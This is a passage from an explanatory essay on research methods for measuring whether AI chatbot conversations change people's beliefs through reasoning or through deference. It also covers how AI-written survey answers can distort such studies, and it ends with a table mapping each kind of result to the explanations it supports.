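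Two weeks later, the devil's advocates were slightly more inclined (by 0.17 SD) to take other people's perspectives in general. This could be a delayed benefit of working out the arguments themselves. But the measure was a self-rating, the analysis was exploratory, the comparison group of essay writers had only ten people, and neither group that talked to the AI gained detectably over the whole study. Participants discussed a new topic in the second session, when they could usefully have been asked to make the first opposing case again and apply it to a changed example.

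### Reading and tracing the conversation

Transcripts can show how people responded to an argument in a way that a later rating can't. Wardle and colleagues read the replies of participants whom the chatbot had failed to talk out of a conspiracy theory. Some had attacked its judgement instead of its evidence. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer," which fits Tomaino's account. Others thought liberals had programmed all AI chatbots.

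All these people might give the same rating before and after the conversation, and so might someone who had checked the evidence and found it weak. The transcript helps to tell them apart, but it is less helpful with people who were persuaded, because a participant who types "good point" three times may have thought hard or not at all. Wardle and colleagues suggest having people think aloud, interviewing them afterwards and recording whether they verify what the AI tells them, since someone who looks up a claim before accepting it isn't just deferring.

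Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message, which can narrow down which argument mattered. If Ruth's rating jumps from 41 to 53 right after the message about keeping the payment, the researcher knows which premise to change in the transfer test. Many people will show no such jump. In the group whose ratings hardly changed, the average shift was about 4 points out of 100, compared with about 44 in the other group.

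Asking people for a number so often may encourage them to stick to it, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers should ask a random half of participants only at the beginning and end.

Moore and colleagues also had a model score how much each message relied on logic, emotion or authority. People's views shifted less when the AI appealed more to authority, both in 32 of the study's own conversations and in 750 earlier debates. The researchers didn't vary the style at random, so this only suggests that citing experts doesn't help. It also doesn't show whether people were deferring to the AI itself.

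Another part of the study comes closer to testing reasoning. Seventy-six people rated the main statement and several beliefs that might support it, before and after the conversation. Someone who comes to agree that social media make people stupid should usually also become more convinced of some reason for it, such as that short videos damage attention. If only their agreement with the main statement changes, they may have accepted it on the AI's word, or for a reason the researchers didn't list. Moore and colleagues used these ratings to check how well simulated participants imitate people, so they didn't report how often the main statement's rating changed alone.

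Simulated participants can't yet replace people in this research. When an ordinary language model played the participant, a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" moved it an average of 7.6 points more than GPT-5's real arguments did. In one case, its support for government censorship of the internet went from 3 to 92 out of 100. Repeating a bare claim would be a useful control with human participants, because any movement it causes can't come from weighing reasons.

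### Answers that an AI wrote

Every test that uses people's own words fails if an AI writes the answers. Asking a harder question doesn't solve this, because a chatbot would have no trouble with the scheme that takes back the payment, and a participant who pasted in its reply would look more thoughtful than most.

Sean Westwood, the political scientist who studied the 2004 online poll, designed an automated survey respondent. In an abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

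Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think that this overstates the danger. An automated respondent that can finish one survey would still have to build up a credible history with a company that monitors its members' devices and past behaviour. They also complain that Westwood withheld the program's code. They treat people who get an AI to help with their written answers as a separate problem, and for measures of reasoning it's the more pressing one. (One of the co-authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and Rothschild used to advise it.)

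So far, fully automated answers seem rare on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older scripted bots. Modern chatbots did better than people on nearly all the study's quality measures, so removing poor answers won't remove theirs. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector.

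People who use AI for their own answers are much more common. In *Generative AI meets open-ended survey responses*, 34 per cent of participants from a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in a survey of 250 people in the summer of 2025. They estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific and more than 80 per cent of those on Mechanical Turk had used AI. They couldn't confirm these cases or tell whether the AI had written the whole answer or tidied up the person's own.

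Random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem, because a conversation with an AI may make people readier to use one for the next task. Suppose people list three reasons on average when they write for themselves and six when an AI writes for them. If 10 per cent of the control group and 20 per cent of the AI group use one, the averages will be

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6.

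People will seem to have learned 0.3 extra reasons from the conversation, although nobody has learned anything. The same study of open questions also found, in simulations, that AI-written answers are more alike than human ones. People who pasted in AI-written answers could therefore appear to have taken the same reasons from the conversation.

Simple precautions may do much to limit AI use on a good platform. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use at all, though there had been little to begin with. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, and the quality of the data got worse. They recommend recording keystrokes, which show whether someone typed an answer gradually or pasted it in, although participants can still retype an AI's text. Spoken explanations in a live interview with follow-up questions would be harder to fake, and the interview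 would also let the researcher change a premise.

### What different results would support

The table assumes that researchers randomly assigned people to the AI or a control group and have good reason to think the answers are people's own, except in the last row.

| Result in the AI group, compared with the control group | Explanation it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings change, and people restate the argument but apply it even when a changed premise breaks it | Repetition | People misread the changed case |
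| Ratings change, and people notice which changes break the argument and which don't | Understanding and acceptance | The AI had already discussed those cases |
| Ratings stay the same or change back, but people pass the transfer test | Understanding without lasting acceptance | People hide a change to look consistent |
| Ratings change, but straight afterwards people can't give or explain a reason | Deference to the AI, or politeness | People can't be bothered to write |
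| People can explain the argument straight afterwards but not a month later, and their ratings stay changed | A change that outlasted its reasons | People make less effort in the second survey |
| The conclusion moves, but no belief that supports it does | Acceptance on the AI's word | The researchers left out the belief that mattered |
| People use the AI's phrases, but their ratings and their answers in fixed units, such as a monthly sum, stay the same | Borrowed wording | The change is too small to detect |
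| A chatbot that asks for reasons changes ratings more than one that corrects grammar | An effect of thinking about reasons or other perspectives | People guess that the researchers want them to reconsider |
| Written answers improve sharply, but spoken ones don't | Answers written with an AI's help | People express themselves better in writing |
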